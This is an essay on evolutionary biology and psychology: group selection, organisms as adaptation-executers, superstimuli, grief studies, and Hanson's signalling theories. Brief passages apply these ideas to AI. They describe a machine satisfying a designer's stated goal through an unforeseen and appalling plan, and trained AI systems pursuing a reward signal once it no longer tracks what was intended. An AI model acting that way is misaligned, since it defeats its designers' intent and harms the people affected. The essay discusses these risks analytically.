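Today's defenders of group selection usually speak of multilevel selection, meaning that selection can act on genes, individuals and groups at the same time. David Sloan Wilson, one of the best known, argues in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* that biologists accept laboratory experiments on every other question, and would have good reason to reject those on group selection only if the conditions were too artificial. He says the experimenters form groups much as groups might form in nature, and a critic who dislikes one set of conditions can repeat the experiment with another. Wilson cites successful experiments with insects, plants and vertebrates, including hens that poultry breeders selected by whole cages rather than individually.

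The experiments succeeded better than the standard models predicted. Wilson's explanation is that those models assume a gene for altruism simply makes its bearer altruistic, so groups with nearly the same genes must behave in nearly the same way. In real groups, he argues, small differences can grow as the members affect each other. To test this, Wilson and William Swenson filled pots with sterilised soil, added six grams of thoroughly blended living soil to each, and grew the same kind of plant in all of them. The pots began with almost identical microbes, yet some soon grew mats of algae and others did not. The researchers then used soil from under the largest plants to start one line of pots, and soil from under the smallest plants to start another. After several rounds, the two lines differed in how well plants grew in them.

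Goodnight found more direct evidence with two species of flour beetle living together. He selected whole communities for either the population size or the emigration rate of one species, and the selected lines came to differ. When he separated the two species, the differences vanished. He then paired each selected species with an unselected strain of the other. The differences in emigration returned but the differences in population size did not, so the differences in population size must have depended on genes in both species at once. Selection among communities can act on such a combination of genes, but selection among individuals of one species cannot.

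Group selection experiments no longer have a perfect record of success. In *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, Dimond (2014) ran an experiment modelled on Wade's, using groups of five female parasitic wasps. He selected for groups that produced more offspring, but the number of offspring did not increase, although the ratio of males to females changed. He adds that under some definitions of "group" his experiment did not involve group selection, which helps to explain why biologists still disagree.

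None of these results shows that Wynne-Edwards was right. Goodnight, who defends multilevel selection, counts the attempt to explain self-regulating populations this way among its "dismal failures". Yudkowsky had accepted in the post that group structure always has some effect, and that evolved ways of enforcing cooperation "change the game entirely". When an economist who edited a journal issue on the subject objected in the comments, Yudkowsky replied that no mathematical geneticist could deny that group selection is possible. But he doubted that it could build complex adaptations over millions of years if those adaptations greatly reduced individuals' fitness and nothing enforced them. He advised amateurs never to propose group selection, because in his experience they always used it to explain some beautiful sacrifice and never did any mathematics.

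That is reasonable advice for amateurs, but it doesn't settle the dispute among professionals. David Sloan Wilson and the ant biologist Edward O. Wilson began *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* by complaining of "theoretical disarray", which they blamed partly on a reluctance to reopen the decisions of the 1960s. Tooby considers those decisions the most important advance in evolutionary biology since Darwin. A commenter on *Group selection update*, a later LessWrong post, fairly summed up the position by saying that experimenters have demonstrated group selection in the laboratory but that its importance in nature remains controversial.

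### How a wish becomes a prediction

Yudkowsky told this story on a blog about bias because he thought the biologists had reasoned backwards. They began with an attractive picture of predators living in balance with their prey, then looked for a way natural selection might produce it, and found group selection. Because they wanted group selection to explain that picture, they never asked what else it might do.

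He developed the point three days later in *Fake Optimization Criteria*. People are good at arguing that almost any goal supports almost any action. An inquisitor can explain why God's love for all his children requires burning some of them. Such arguments can persuade other people to do what the speaker wants, but they have no effect on natural selection. Yudkowsky therefore recommended that students look at evolution to see what follows when a process really does favour one criterion, whatever anyone would like that criterion to imply.

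*Anthropomorphic Optimism*, from August 2008, explains why the ugly answers don't come to mind. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a tribe that expects a food shortage. Someone might propose that each couple have only one child, but nobody would propose that everyone have as many children as possible and then hunt and eat the neighbours' children. That plan never occurs to anyone, because a brain can't examine every possible plan and goes straight to the few that the person might find acceptable. This shortcut saves time when people plan for themselves. When they predict what some other process will produce, it hides most of the possibilities, and what remains looks like the complete list.

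This is a plausible explanation of the mistake, but Yudkowsky gave little evidence that Wynne-Edwards and the others reasoned this way. One commenter noted that they might have started from the fact that elephants and lions have few young. Yudkowsky also didn't name anyone who predicted the cannibalism before Wade's experiment, and people often find a result obvious once they know it. Another reader defended reasoning backwards, since mathematicians often guess a theorem before looking for the proof. A third replied that a finished proof holds whatever else turns out to be true, while someone arguing about the world can nearly always find some supporting facts and ignore the rest.

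The *Group Selection* page on the LessWrong community's wiki calls the episode "a clear-cut case in point of the dangers of anthropomorphism". Phil Goetz, one of the page's editors, added a dissenting view.

Yudkowsky meant the lesson to apply beyond biology, and he closed *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* by saying that studying evolution is good training for thinking about other "weird mindish processes" that don't work as people do. One reader asked whether the audience was now ready to hear about AI. A designer who plans to give a machine a goal such as making people happy will likewise imagine how he would pursue it himself, and will think only of plans he could accept. The machine would search by its own criterion, and the plan that scores highest might be one that never occurred to him. Yudkowsky's earlier example of a galaxy full of tiny smiling faces resembles the beetles' cannibalism,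 because in both cases the process meets the stated criterion in a way that appalls the people who stated it.

The beetles show that this can happen, but not how often it would happen with machines. Natural selection has no model of what people want, whereas an AI might have a detailed one. Yudkowsky's 2006 reply to Hibbard answers part of this objection by arguing that a machine that knows what its designers wanted will still act on the goal it has. Whether designers can make what people want part of that goal is a separate question, which the history of group selection does not help answer.

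### The psychological unity of humankind

Judging other people by ourselves usually works well. Yudkowsky explained why in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, posted in June 2008, using an argument that Tooby and Cosmides had made in the early 1990s. A complex adaptation, such as an eye or an emotion, needs many genes working together. Suppose it needs ten, and each is present in 10 per cent of people. If people inherit these genes independently, the chance that one person has all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. There were fewer than seven billion people in 2008, so probably nobody would have had the complete adaptation.

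Even if someone did have all ten genes, selection could hardly preserve the combination. A parent with a single copy of each gene passes on all ten to about one child in a thousand, because each gene has an even chance of being inherited. An adaptation that almost no child inherits whole cannot spread, however useful it is. The full set is much more common when the individual genes are common. If each is present in 90 per cent of people, about 35 per cent have the full set, and if each is present in 99 per cent, about 90 per cent do.

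Complex adaptations evolve one part at a time, with each new part depending on earlier ones, so the earlier parts tend to be nearly universal by the time selection adds the later ones. People can differ in the newest parts and in how strongly the old parts operate. One person may be quicker to anger than another, but one family is very unlikely to have a complex emotion that the rest of humanity lacks.

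Men and women are the obvious exception, since their bodies differ in many complicated ways. But both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both kinds of body, though each person uses only some of them, and a single gene on the Y chromosome normally starts male development. Sinervo's own research includes another case, male side-blotched lizards, which have orange, blue or yellow throats. Each colour goes with a different way of competing for females. Simple genetic differences can determine which strategy a male uses if all the lizards carry most of the genes that the strategies need.

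A harder objection is that genes are not always inherited independently. The ruff, a wading bird, has three kinds of male. One defends a territory, one lives alongside the territorial males, and one looks like a female. In 2016 two research teams traced the differences to a block of about a hundred neighbouring genes, which a bird inherits as a unit because part of the chromosome is reversed. If ten genes, each carried by one person in ten, are always inherited together, then one person in ten has all of them, rather than one in ten billion. A minority could then have a complex adaptation of its own. Such blocks seem to be uncommon, and nobody has found one that gives some people a different kind of mind, but the calculation does not rule them out.

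Recent selection is a further difficulty. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, but in the last ten thousand years, mutations that preserve it into adulthood have become common in several human populations that herd cattle or camels. In December 2007 the anthropologist John Hawks and his colleagues argued that human evolution had sped up over the same period because larger populations produced more mutations. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, roughly half of what a gene with a 3 per cent advantage needs to spread through a population of 100,000. In that time, single genes with large advantages can become common, as the milk mutations did, and many genes with small effects can become slightly more or less common, but there is much less time for a long series of genes to spread when each depends on the one before.

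Shared machinery also allows more variety than people expect. In 1880 Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table. Some reported an image almost as clear as the real scene, while others saw nothing and had assumed that "mental imagery" was a figure of speech. The two groups had lived together without noticing the difference. The unity Yudkowsky described is therefore one of basic design, and it doesn't guarantee that one person can guess another's experience correctly.

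### Empathy and the space of possible minds

A person can predict how a friend will take an insult by imagining receiving it himself. His own brain supplies the anger, so he needs no theory of how anger works. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, from July 2008, Yudkowsky explained that this method is reliable because the two brains have the same design. When the other mind has a different design, the method gives no warning, because the brain still produces an answer that feels just as natural.

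He found the result in science fiction, where aliens look like actors in make-up and have human feelings. An earlier post, *Mind Projection Fallacy*, describes old magazine covers on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed the monster would too, as though attractiveness were a property of the woman and not a reaction in human brains. A giant insect with its own evolutionary history would have no reason to react that way. Our ancestors never had to allow for such differences, because every mind they met that could plan and talk was human.

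*The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, which Yudkowsky posted the day after *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, applies this to AI. He pictured a map of all possible minds, on which humanity is a small dot. He thought asking what AIs will be like was a trick question, because "AI" covers almost everything outside the dot. He noted that a trillion bits can describe about two to the power of a trillion designs, any one of which could disprove a claim that all minds have some property or confirm a claim that at least one mind has it.

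The number of possible minds is an argument against the claim that every intelligent machine must be kind, or that every one must be cruel, but it isn't evidence about which minds people will build. Engineers choose designs that do something they want, rather than picking at random, and they may copy features of the human mind, the only example they have. Similarly, nearly all strings of a trillion letters are gibberish, but we can infer little from that about the books in a library.

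Bostrom took up the picture in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill have nearly identical brains compared with the range of minds that could exist, and that they seem about as different as two people can be only because we measure them on a human scale. This introduced his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Like Yudkowsky's count, the thesis concerns what is possible. On what is likely, Bostrom thought that an AI whose only aim was to count the grains of sand on a beach would be easier to build than one with human values, because its goal is much simpler to specify.

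## Organisms as executers of old adaptations

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of a gene, but animals don't try to spread their genes. In their 1992 chapter *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides wrote that organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. A fitness-maximiser would work out what would spread its genes most in each new situation, while an adaptation-executer acts on its evolved drives, whether or not they still serve fitness.

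Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximisers will ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how well it matched the salt that people needed and could find in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. Selection affects Susan's breakfast only through the mechanisms she inherited. Some of these may work by giving her goals, such as staying warm or protecting a baby, but not the goal of maximising fitness.

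Yudkowsky took up the phrase on 11 November 2007 in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, with taste as his main example. People in rich countries still have the liking for sugar and fat that suited their hungry ancestors. He wrote that a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find. (Honey has more sugar, so this is true only of the combination.)

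People often speak of what a trait is "for" as if this were one fact about it. Yudkowsky separated a trait's cause, shape, consequence and meaning:

- The cause of a taste bud is a long history of people who liked sugar, ate apples and had children.
- Its shape is a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make a person want more food like the last mouthful.
- Its consequence is whatever it leads to now. Yudkowsky's example was eating chocolate, getting fat, having fewer dates and then having fewer children, though he gave no evidence for the last two steps.
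- Its meaning is what eating chocolate is worth to the person eating it, which he left to each person's moral philosophy.

An organism contains the physical form of an adaptation but not its purpose. Yudkowsky compared this with a screwdriver, whose designer imagined it turning screws. The screwdriver contains no trace of that intention, and a murderer can use it as a weapon, or a child can use it as a chisel. A taste bud likewise contains no record of the famines that made it useful, and it can't detect that the famines have ended.

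*Adaptation Executors*, a later page on the LessWrong wiki, uses taste to distinguish executing adaptations from maximising fitness. If taste buds maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. In fact, most of these people still want cheeseburgers.

### Reward as a stand-in for fitness

Two days later, in *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, Yudkowsky explained why selection produced animals that want food rather than descendants. A squirrel has to know where the nuts are. Its brain can learn this by looking, but its genes can't store it, because nut trees die long before a mutation could spread.

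A squirrel's brain can't learn that eating nuts helps it reproduce. After eating a nut in autumn, a squirrel has to digest it, store fat, burn the fat through the winter, mate and go through pregnancy before it has young the next year. Yudkowsky thought only human brains could follow a chain that long. Natural selection can favor eating nuts without any animal understanding the chain, because squirrels that ate well left more young.

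Reinforcement learning combines the two processes. An animal repeats actions like those that brought a reward before. To learn about food this way, it needs a sense of which foods taste alike, a gut sensor for calories or sickness, and a way to strengthen the urge to eat foods like the last good one. Genes determine what counts as a reward, and the brain learns how to get it. Selection has already made calories rewarding, so the squirrel never has to discover that they lead to offspring.

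A reward for reproduction would be closer to fitness, but it would come too late to teach the animal much. Suppose a squirrel eats 50 nuts and seeds a day for 100 days before it breeds. It would then have to judge 5,000 pieces of food from a single signal, whether it had a litter. That result would also depend on the weather and the local hawks. The gut responds to food much sooner. For the same reason, a bird learns to fly by noticing which wingbeats make it lurch rather than from how many eggs it later lays.

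An animal with enough foresight wouldn't have to wait for a reward. Chimpanzees have a little foresight. In a 1970 experiment that Yudkowsky cited, they learned to choose between two keys by working back through a series of five transparent boxes, each containing the key to the next, to see which key led to food. He knew of no animal outside the primates that could do this, though one reader suggested crows, octopuses, whales and dolphins. Even a chimpanzee would need far more foresight to work out how food affects the number of its young.

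One reader mocked the idea that DNA embodies truths that baffle a squirrel. He wrote that a dropped brick obeys the laws of gravity perfectly, so perhaps we should appoint bricks as professors of physics. But a brick doesn't need a history of trial and error to fall, whereas squirrels have calorie sensors because calories led to offspring. If chewiness had led to offspring instead, squirrels would probably have chewiness sensors.

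Reward can stand in for fitness only while the two are correlated. Yudkowsky mentioned three ways the correlation could end: calories could become harmful, sex could stop leading to children, and marketers could learn what triggers the reward and sell those triggers. Later readers saw the same weakness in trained AI systems.

### Superstimuli

A superstimulus is an object that triggers a response more strongly than whatever the response evolved for. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. Around 1950 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands.

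In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (March 2007), Yudkowsky applied the idea to consumer products. A chocolate bar matches our taste buds more closely than any food our ancestors ate. He used a machine learning term to describe the bar's taste, calling it a point that "wasn't in the training dataset". Computer games do something similar with well-judged challenges, rising scores and companionship. He reported that at least three people had died after playing online for days without rest.

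He blamed competition for making this worse. If making a game 5 per cent more addictive wins half of a rival's customers, every company has a reason to do it, even when the game is already harming its players. Companies have less incentive to make food healthy, because customers can't taste how healthy it is.

Hanson replied that people who can't resist sweets can choose to work and shop where nobody displays them. On this view, the case for regulation depends on people underestimating their own weakness. One reader had never bought *World of Warcraft* because he expected to become addicted. Another suggested that the number of miserable addicts was good evidence that people do underestimate the danger.

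Yudkowsky also argued that resisting temptation uses up a limited supply of mental energy, so a superstimulus would exhaust it faster. Many psychologists believed this in 2007, but in 2016 a joint replication by more than 20 laboratories found almost no effect. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on this claim, since a stronger temptation can be harder to resist even if willpower doesn't run out.

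He ended by describing a novel in which humanity goes extinct because artificial children are cuter and more fun to raise than real ones. He speculated that birth rates in rich countries may be falling because the market keeps offering more tempting alternatives to parenthood, while changing nappies remains as unpleasant as before.

### Contraception, dynasties and a chess computer

Contraception seems to fit the definition easily. Selection gave people a desire for sex, which used to lead to children, and people with condoms can satisfy that desire without having any. A commenter who argued that organisms do maximise their expected fitness objected that contraception may help a family's genes by letting parents invest more in each child. This is possible in principle, since a couple whose two children each have three children will have more grandchildren than a couple whose five children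 each have one.

The evidence is against this as a general explanation. In 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson published a study of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. Small families had richer and better-educated descendants, but not more of them. That is what one would expect if parents care about how their children do in life rather than maximise copies of their genes.

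People who do want many descendants are harder to describe as executers of old adaptations. One reader of the superstimuli post wrote that the thought of his line stretching far into the future drove him to study and earn money, and that he planned to write a family constitution. Another replied that most people feel only the "symptoms of the biological imperative", and that an artificial child might satisfy them if it looked enough like its parents. But even the first reader was not quite a fitness-maximiser, because he wanted to pass on his values as well as his money, and he said that a line could be one of blood or of values.

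Someone could still adopt the spread of his genes as his only goal. Tooby and Cosmides thought such a goal was probably impossible to build into any computing system. Yudkowsky disagreed in *Thou Art Godshatter*, his post on why selection left people with many desires. He wrote that a mind that reasons only about reproduction is possible in principle, but that evolution can't rewrite a whole brain at once to produce one. If he is right, "adaptation-executer" describes the animals that selection has produced, and one man who cared only about spreading his genes would not refute it.

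The commenter who defended contraception also attacked the distinction itself. He wrote that calling an organism an adaptation-executer is like calling the chess computer Deep Blue an instruction executor. He argued that Deep Blue tries to win by executing instructions, and organisms try to spread their genes by executing adaptations. In his view, organisms fail in strange surroundings because their expectations are wrong, just as Deep Blue can lose by misjudging a position.

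Others answered that Deep Blue's program calculates how good its position is and looks for moves that improve it, whereas nothing in most animals' brains calculates fitness. They added that if a childless person's suicide also counts as an attempt to maximise expected fitness, the theory allows any behaviour.

The commenter was right that both descriptions can be true of the same thing, and the comparison is closer than his critics allowed. Deep Blue could rarely calculate as far ahead as checkmate, so it scored positions by signs of a likely win, such as how many pieces each side had, which stood in for winning as calories do for offspring. If the rules changed so that the first player to lose all his pieces won, the program would go on protecting its queen. Under the original rules, "it tries to win" and "it follows its scoring rule" predict much the same moves, but after the change only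 the second would help predict them. Cheap sugar and reliable contraception have put people in a similar position.

### The grief study

In February 2009 Yudkowsky praised an experiment that seemed to show an old adaptation still calibrated to ancestral conditions. *Human Grief* (Crawford, Salter and Jang, 1989) asked people to judge how much parents would grieve for a child who died. According to a reader who found the paper, participants imagined a car accident that killed two sons or two daughters of different ages, and said which death the parent would grieve for more. The study used ten ages, from one day to 50 years. The researchers turned the answers into a scale using the psychologist Louis Thurstone's method, which places two ages further apart the more consistently people choose one over the other.

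They compared this scale with reproductive value, roughly the number of children a person of a given age can still expect to have. Suppose half of all girls die before 15 and the survivors have four children each. A newborn girl can then expect two children and a girl of 15 can expect four. The number falls after that as she has her children and ages. The value rises much less between birth and 15 where almost every child survives, as in modern Canada.

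The grief ratings matched reproductive value better than age. They also matched the reproductive values of !Kung women, from a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa, better than those of people in British Columbia. Yudkowsky gave the !Kung correlation as 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a comment on *The Evolutionary-Cognitive Boundary*, another post from that month, he said he had read only a summary of the study. After a reader found the paper, he reported that the correlations were as described. He concluded that grief can't be a calculation of reproductive value, even an unconscious one, because such a calculation would have adjusted to Canadian conditions.

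The result is weaker than it looks because the correlation of 0.92 compares ten ages, not individual people. Yudkowsky took this correlation, with 221 participants, as strong evidence. Even if the ten ages were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.98. They are not independent, since neighbouring ages have similar values on both curves, and any two curves that rise in childhood and fall later will correlate well. A reader made this objection in a long 2020 critique, and added that reproductive value does not account for how much care a child still needs.

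Readers in 2009 disagreed about whether the researchers had really made a prediction. One called the study a just-so story and wanted researchers to register such predictions in advance. Another thought it was the obvious experiment for testing the theory, and doubted that scientists would collect grief ratings and then look for a curve to fit them. The !Kung are also an imperfect substitute for our ancestors. One commenter wrote that cattle farmers had pushed them off better land and that their diet and way of life had changed greatly.

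The study also did not measure grief itself, because participants judged what other people would feel. Yudkowsky defended this choice by arguing that parents protect a child because of the grief they imagine beforehand. But the participants may only have shared an opinion about which deaths are saddest. *When a Child Dies* (Littlefield and Rushton, 1986) instead used ratings from 263 parents who had lost a child.

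In *Grief Intensity Following the Loss of a Twin and Other Relatives*, Segal and Bouchard (1993) found that people who had lost an identical twin reported more grief than people who had lost a fraternal twin. Kin selection predicts this, because identical twins share all their genes. But identical twins also tend to be closer companions, which could produce the same difference.

*Grief Functions as an Honest Indicator of Commitment* offers another evolutionary explanation of grief. It starts from the harms of grief, which include illness, drug abuse and perhaps an earlier death. The dead can give nothing in return. But if people choose friends and partners who show that they form lasting attachments, grief could bring benefits that outweigh these harms, because it is hard to fake. In the January lecture *Why Do We Grieve?*, May (2026) called grief a "biological enigma" and suggested that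 adults may grieve only as a side effect of emotions that are useful in childhood. After nearly four decades, biologists had not settled whether grief is an adaptation.

### The dispute over evolutionary psychology

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin published the best-known attack on this kind of reasoning, a paper about side effects. They began with the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left where a dome rests on arches. Any dome built this way has such spaces, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divide an animal into traits, invent a use for each one and, if that explanation fails, invent another. They wanted biologists to also consider accident, the constraints of growth and the side effects of other traits.

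Williams had already cautioned biologists in 1966 to call something an adaptation only when they had to. Yudkowsky also allowed that some traits might be side effects rather than adaptations. In his post on grief, he wondered whether the human habit of counting sunk costs was an adaptation or an "unfortunate spandrel".

He was much harsher about Gould himself. In *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* (November 2007), he accused Gould of deliberately misrepresenting evolutionary biology to the public and of taking credit for correcting errors that others had already corrected. His strongest support came from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who wrote in 1995 that colleagues found Gould's ideas too confused to bother with, and that Gould was giving outsiders a largely false picture of the theory.

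Maynard Smith's remarks support the charge that Gould misled his readers, but not that he meant to. Gould's opponents also had a stake in the quarrel. Gould wrote in 1997 that he knew of no mechanism except natural selection that could build structures as well designed as eyes, so he accepted the central point of *An Alien God*. The post's warning against learning the subject from Gould alone was reasonable, but its treatment of his motives was unfair. It may also have given Yudkowsky's readers a reason to ignore the 1979 paper, whose argument doesn't depend on Gould's reputation.

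Later critics concentrated on psychology. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) were still arguing against a "blank slate" view that the mind consists mainly of general-purpose learning and reasoning. Their alternative is more specific than the claim that evolution shaped the mind. Buller (2000) summarises it as the view that the mind contains "hundreds or thousands" of genetically specified modules, each an adaptation to a particular ancestral problem.

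In his 2005 book *Adapting Minds*, the philosopher David Buller argued that we know too little about our ancestors' lives to list those problems, and that human minds have kept evolving since the Pleistocene. He also re-examined the field's most famous findings, including Martin Daly and Margo Wilson's report that stepparents abuse and kill children far more often than genetic parents do. Buller suggested that officials might be quicker to record abuse when a stepparent was present. Daly and Wilson answered that the difference is greatest for killings, which are the hardest to overlook.

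In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020), the philosopher Subrena Smith argued that to explain a modern behaviour as an adaptation, a researcher must show that a particular mechanism produces it, that our ancestors had the same mechanism, and that selection favoured it for doing the same job. Minds don't fossilise, and people may have learned the behaviour or produce it through a newer mechanism. Smith concluded that the field has no way to match modern mechanisms to ancestral ones.

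The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists untestability and story-telling among the field's standard problems. Defenders reply that biologists infer the functions of organs from their design without seeing the ancestors that had them, and that comparisons across cultures and species can help rule out learning. This is a good answer where the mechanism is well understood, as with taste, but a weaker one for something like jealousy, where researchers can observe the behaviour but don't know the mechanism.

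Yudkowsky's main point requires only that selection shaped some of our drives and that those drives persist when they no longer serve fitness, which is much less than evolutionary psychology claims. The liking for sugar and the popularity of contraception are enough to show this. Explaining why people grieve, or why managers are rude to their staff, requires identifying the mechanism and what it did for our ancestors, and Buller's and Smith's objections are strongest against claims of that kind.

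## Hidden motives: in the genes or in the mind?

Hanson specialised in such claims, most of them unflattering. In his September 2005 essay *The Cynic's Conundrum*, he called a belief cynical if it holds that people have low motives or are hypocritical about their motives. He added that a cynic can admit that high motives dominate people's conscious thoughts and still claim that low ones explain their behaviour better.

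This led Hanson to think that many errors like overconfidence and wishful thinking help people look good to others while believing themselves sincere. Psychologists often treat such errors as faults in a mind that is trying to be accurate. But a man who overrates his own generosity may persuade his friends that he is generous. If persuading friends helped our ancestors more than accuracy did, selection would have preserved the error, and learning about it won't remove it.

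Some experiments support him. *Why Health Is Not Special* (Hanson 2002) cites one in which people overestimated how generous they would be but predicted other people's generosity accurately. Someone who was bad at judging generosity would get both wrong. In another experiment, people deciding whether to reward their helpers for effort or for results tended to choose whichever cost them less.

### Signals and self-deception

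Signalling is behaviour whose function is to show others that one has some quality. Economists add that the action must be more worthwhile for people who have the quality than for people who are faking it, because otherwise the fakers would do it too.

Hanson's main example was loyalty. Grooming a friend takes little effort, and someone who plans to betray him can keep grooming him until the day before. A yearly feast is harder to fake because the host puts in all the effort at once for goodwill that he will enjoy over many months. If that goodwill is worth one unit a month and a feast takes five units of effort, a host who plans to stay for a year comes out seven units ahead, while one who plans to leave in two months loses three. Grooming that takes 0.3 units of effort a month is worthwhile for both of them, so the friend can't use it to judge who will still be loyal next year.

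The biologist Robert Trivers proposed a reason for the hypocrisy in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Once animals have evolved to notice deception, selection favours deceivers who believe what they say. Yudkowsky also argued this in 2001.

Hanson also quoted a kinder explanation from another biologist, Richard Alexander, who suggested that people who don't know their own deeper motives are more trustworthy. Someone who helps a friend without weighing the costs and benefits is presumably less likely to stop when the balance changes.

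Hanson applied these ideas to one institution after another. In "Politics isn't about Policy", from September 2008, he wrote that pupils eagerly elect class presidents without knowing what policies a class president could affect. He thought they cared about which group of pupils would gain status, and that adult politics was similar. The post also listed similar claims, including that food isn't about nutrition and that school isn't about learning.

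Two months later he applied the idea to people who enjoy holding unusual opinions. In a passage that Econlib (2008) reprinted, he described the deep pleasure of sharing with friends a belief that most people reject, and called this feeling "EVIL". Bryan Caplan asked whether Hanson should then stop holding meet-ups for Overcoming Bias readers.

None of this requires people to be scheming. Hanson's colleague Tyler Cowen, describing Hanson's views in *Discover Your Inner Economist*, used the example of a ninety-year-old woman knitting. She isn't thinking about how to attract a man, but on Hanson's view she probably enjoys knitting because of some inclination that once helped people find mates and raise children.

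### Medicine as a show of care

Hanson's most detailed case concerns medicine. In March 2008 he announced in the Overcoming Bias post *Showing That You Care* that *Medical Hypotheses* had published a paper he had written ten years earlier. Caplan, on Econlib (2008), called the paper one of Hanson's "greatest unpublishable papers". At the time, the journal's editor chose papers himself, without peer review, so publication is weak evidence that the theory is right. Hanson had already explained the theory at length in his 2002 essay, where he thanks Yudkowsky for comments on a draft.

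He began with a 1970s experiment in which the RAND Corporation randomly gave some of its 5,000 participants free medical care for three to five years and made others pay nearly the full price. People with free care used about a third more of it. They got more glasses and more fillings, and they also lost more days to illness or to dealing with doctors. Otherwise their health was not significantly better. The researchers' best estimate was that free care added seven weeks of life, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

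Hanson argued that most Americans resemble the group with free care because they pay little for each treatment. That group received a third more care, so a quarter of its care was extra. The United States was spending 14 per cent of national income on medicine, which implied that about 3.5 per cent of it went on care that hardly affected health. This claim covered only the extra care, but it was still a little too strong, because the experiment found that free care improved blood pressure among poor patients with high blood pressure.

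Patients also seemed uninterested in how good their care was. Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, which ranged from 1 to 5 per cent among the hospitals patients could choose. Only four of 474 surgical patients said the figures had influenced their choice, and 8 per cent were willing to pay $50 to see them. In another study, a hospital with twice the death rate of its rival lost just 0.8 per cent of its patients as a result, but a hospital lost 9 per cent because of a press report of one suspicious death.

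Hanson explained all this by looking at small groups of hunter-gatherers. The Ache of Paraguay fall ill or get injured about once a month, usually for around four days. Family and associates bring them food, and people who give more tend to receive more when they are ill or injured themselves. Anyone who doesn't help looks disloyal. Our ancestors would have been judged the same way, and Hanson thought we inherited habits of mind that treat care during illness as proof of loyalty.

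Hanson compared medical care to a box of chocolates. The giver chooses a box large enough to distinguish himself from people who care less, rather than estimating how hungry the other person is. He gets no credit for quality that only he knows about, so only the chocolates' public reputation matters. That would explain why a news story influenced more patients than a table of death rates. Hanson assumed that people really do care about their allies and also want their allies to know it.

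The theory even offers a reason for telling other people how to live. Suppose you have a friend who may not be your ally in ten years. You care about his future mainly if he will still be your ally, so you want him to plan as though he will keep his allies, but he also has to plan for losing them. Hanson assumed that people with few allies suffer more crises, such as beatings, and so have less reason to invest in their long-term health. You will then want your friend to look after his health more than he wants to himself, especially if he has few other allies. Hanson thought this was why people worry more about liquor stores in poor neighbourhoods than in rich ones.

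His referees were not convinced. One objected that a taxpayer won't care much about the treatment of a single anonymous stranger, so it is hard to see what alliance the taxpayer is strengthening. A blog reader's suggestion helps with this problem. He proposed that people may want everyone watching to see that they are caring, whoever the patient is. He had noticed that he was afraid of seeming heartless when he said he didn't favour nationalised health care.

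Another reader, on Overcoming Bias, thought that sickness simply arouses strong pity. Pity would explain much of the spending, though not by itself why people take so little notice of death rates. They may have ordinary reasons for that too. Most of the heart patients had not heard of Pennsylvania's figures before their operations, and many people rely on their own doctor to choose a surgeon.

In *Cooperating to show that you care*, Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021) use a mathematical model to show that Hanson's basic mechanism can work. In their model, costly help can honestly signal how much the helper has at stake in another's welfare. But similar models can support different explanations of the same behavior. In 1685 the doctors of the dying Charles II blistered his scalp and prodded him with a red-hot poker. Hanson suspects that they needed to prove how much they cared, according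 to 80,000 Hours' *Why we have to lie to ourselves*. *Aversive medical treatments signal a need for support* offers a model in which the patient sends the signal. People can fake illness to get looked after, and only someone who really needs help will accept a painful treatment. This explanation might apply to many ordinary patients, though less to Charles II, who hardly needed to prove that he was ill.

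Hanson defended himself against the charge of story-telling by saying that he explained many puzzles with a few plausible assumptions. This is a reasonable standard, but he chose the assumptions after collecting the puzzles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. He did predict that medical spending would keep rising as a share of income, and in the United States it had passed 17 per cent by 2023. But nearly everyone else predicted the same, because populations were ageing and treatments were getting more expensive.

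### Near and far thinking

In a review published in *Science* in November 2008, the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope argued that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, about strangers, and about events that may never happen. For example, people invited to a lecture consider how interesting it will be if it is next year, but whether the time is convenient if it is tomorrow. People also take bigger risks in bets on the distant future.

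Hanson called the two styles "near" and "far". *Near/Far Thinking*, by Babcock, Nesov and Grognor, reproduces his lists of features for each. Near thinking involves the here and now, concrete detail and what is feasible, while far thinking involves distant places and times, other people and unlikely global events. Each item tends to bring the rest of its list to mind.

A few days after the review appeared, Hanson argued in "Abstract/Distant Future Bias" that these associations must mislead us, because the future will contain as much detail as the present. He expected people to be too confident about the future, to rely on loose theories and to neglect what is feasible. He also expected them to easily imagine a great conflict between their own deepest values and a united, alien enemy. He was then debating Yudkowsky about how fast AI would improve, and he asked whether this sounded familiar.

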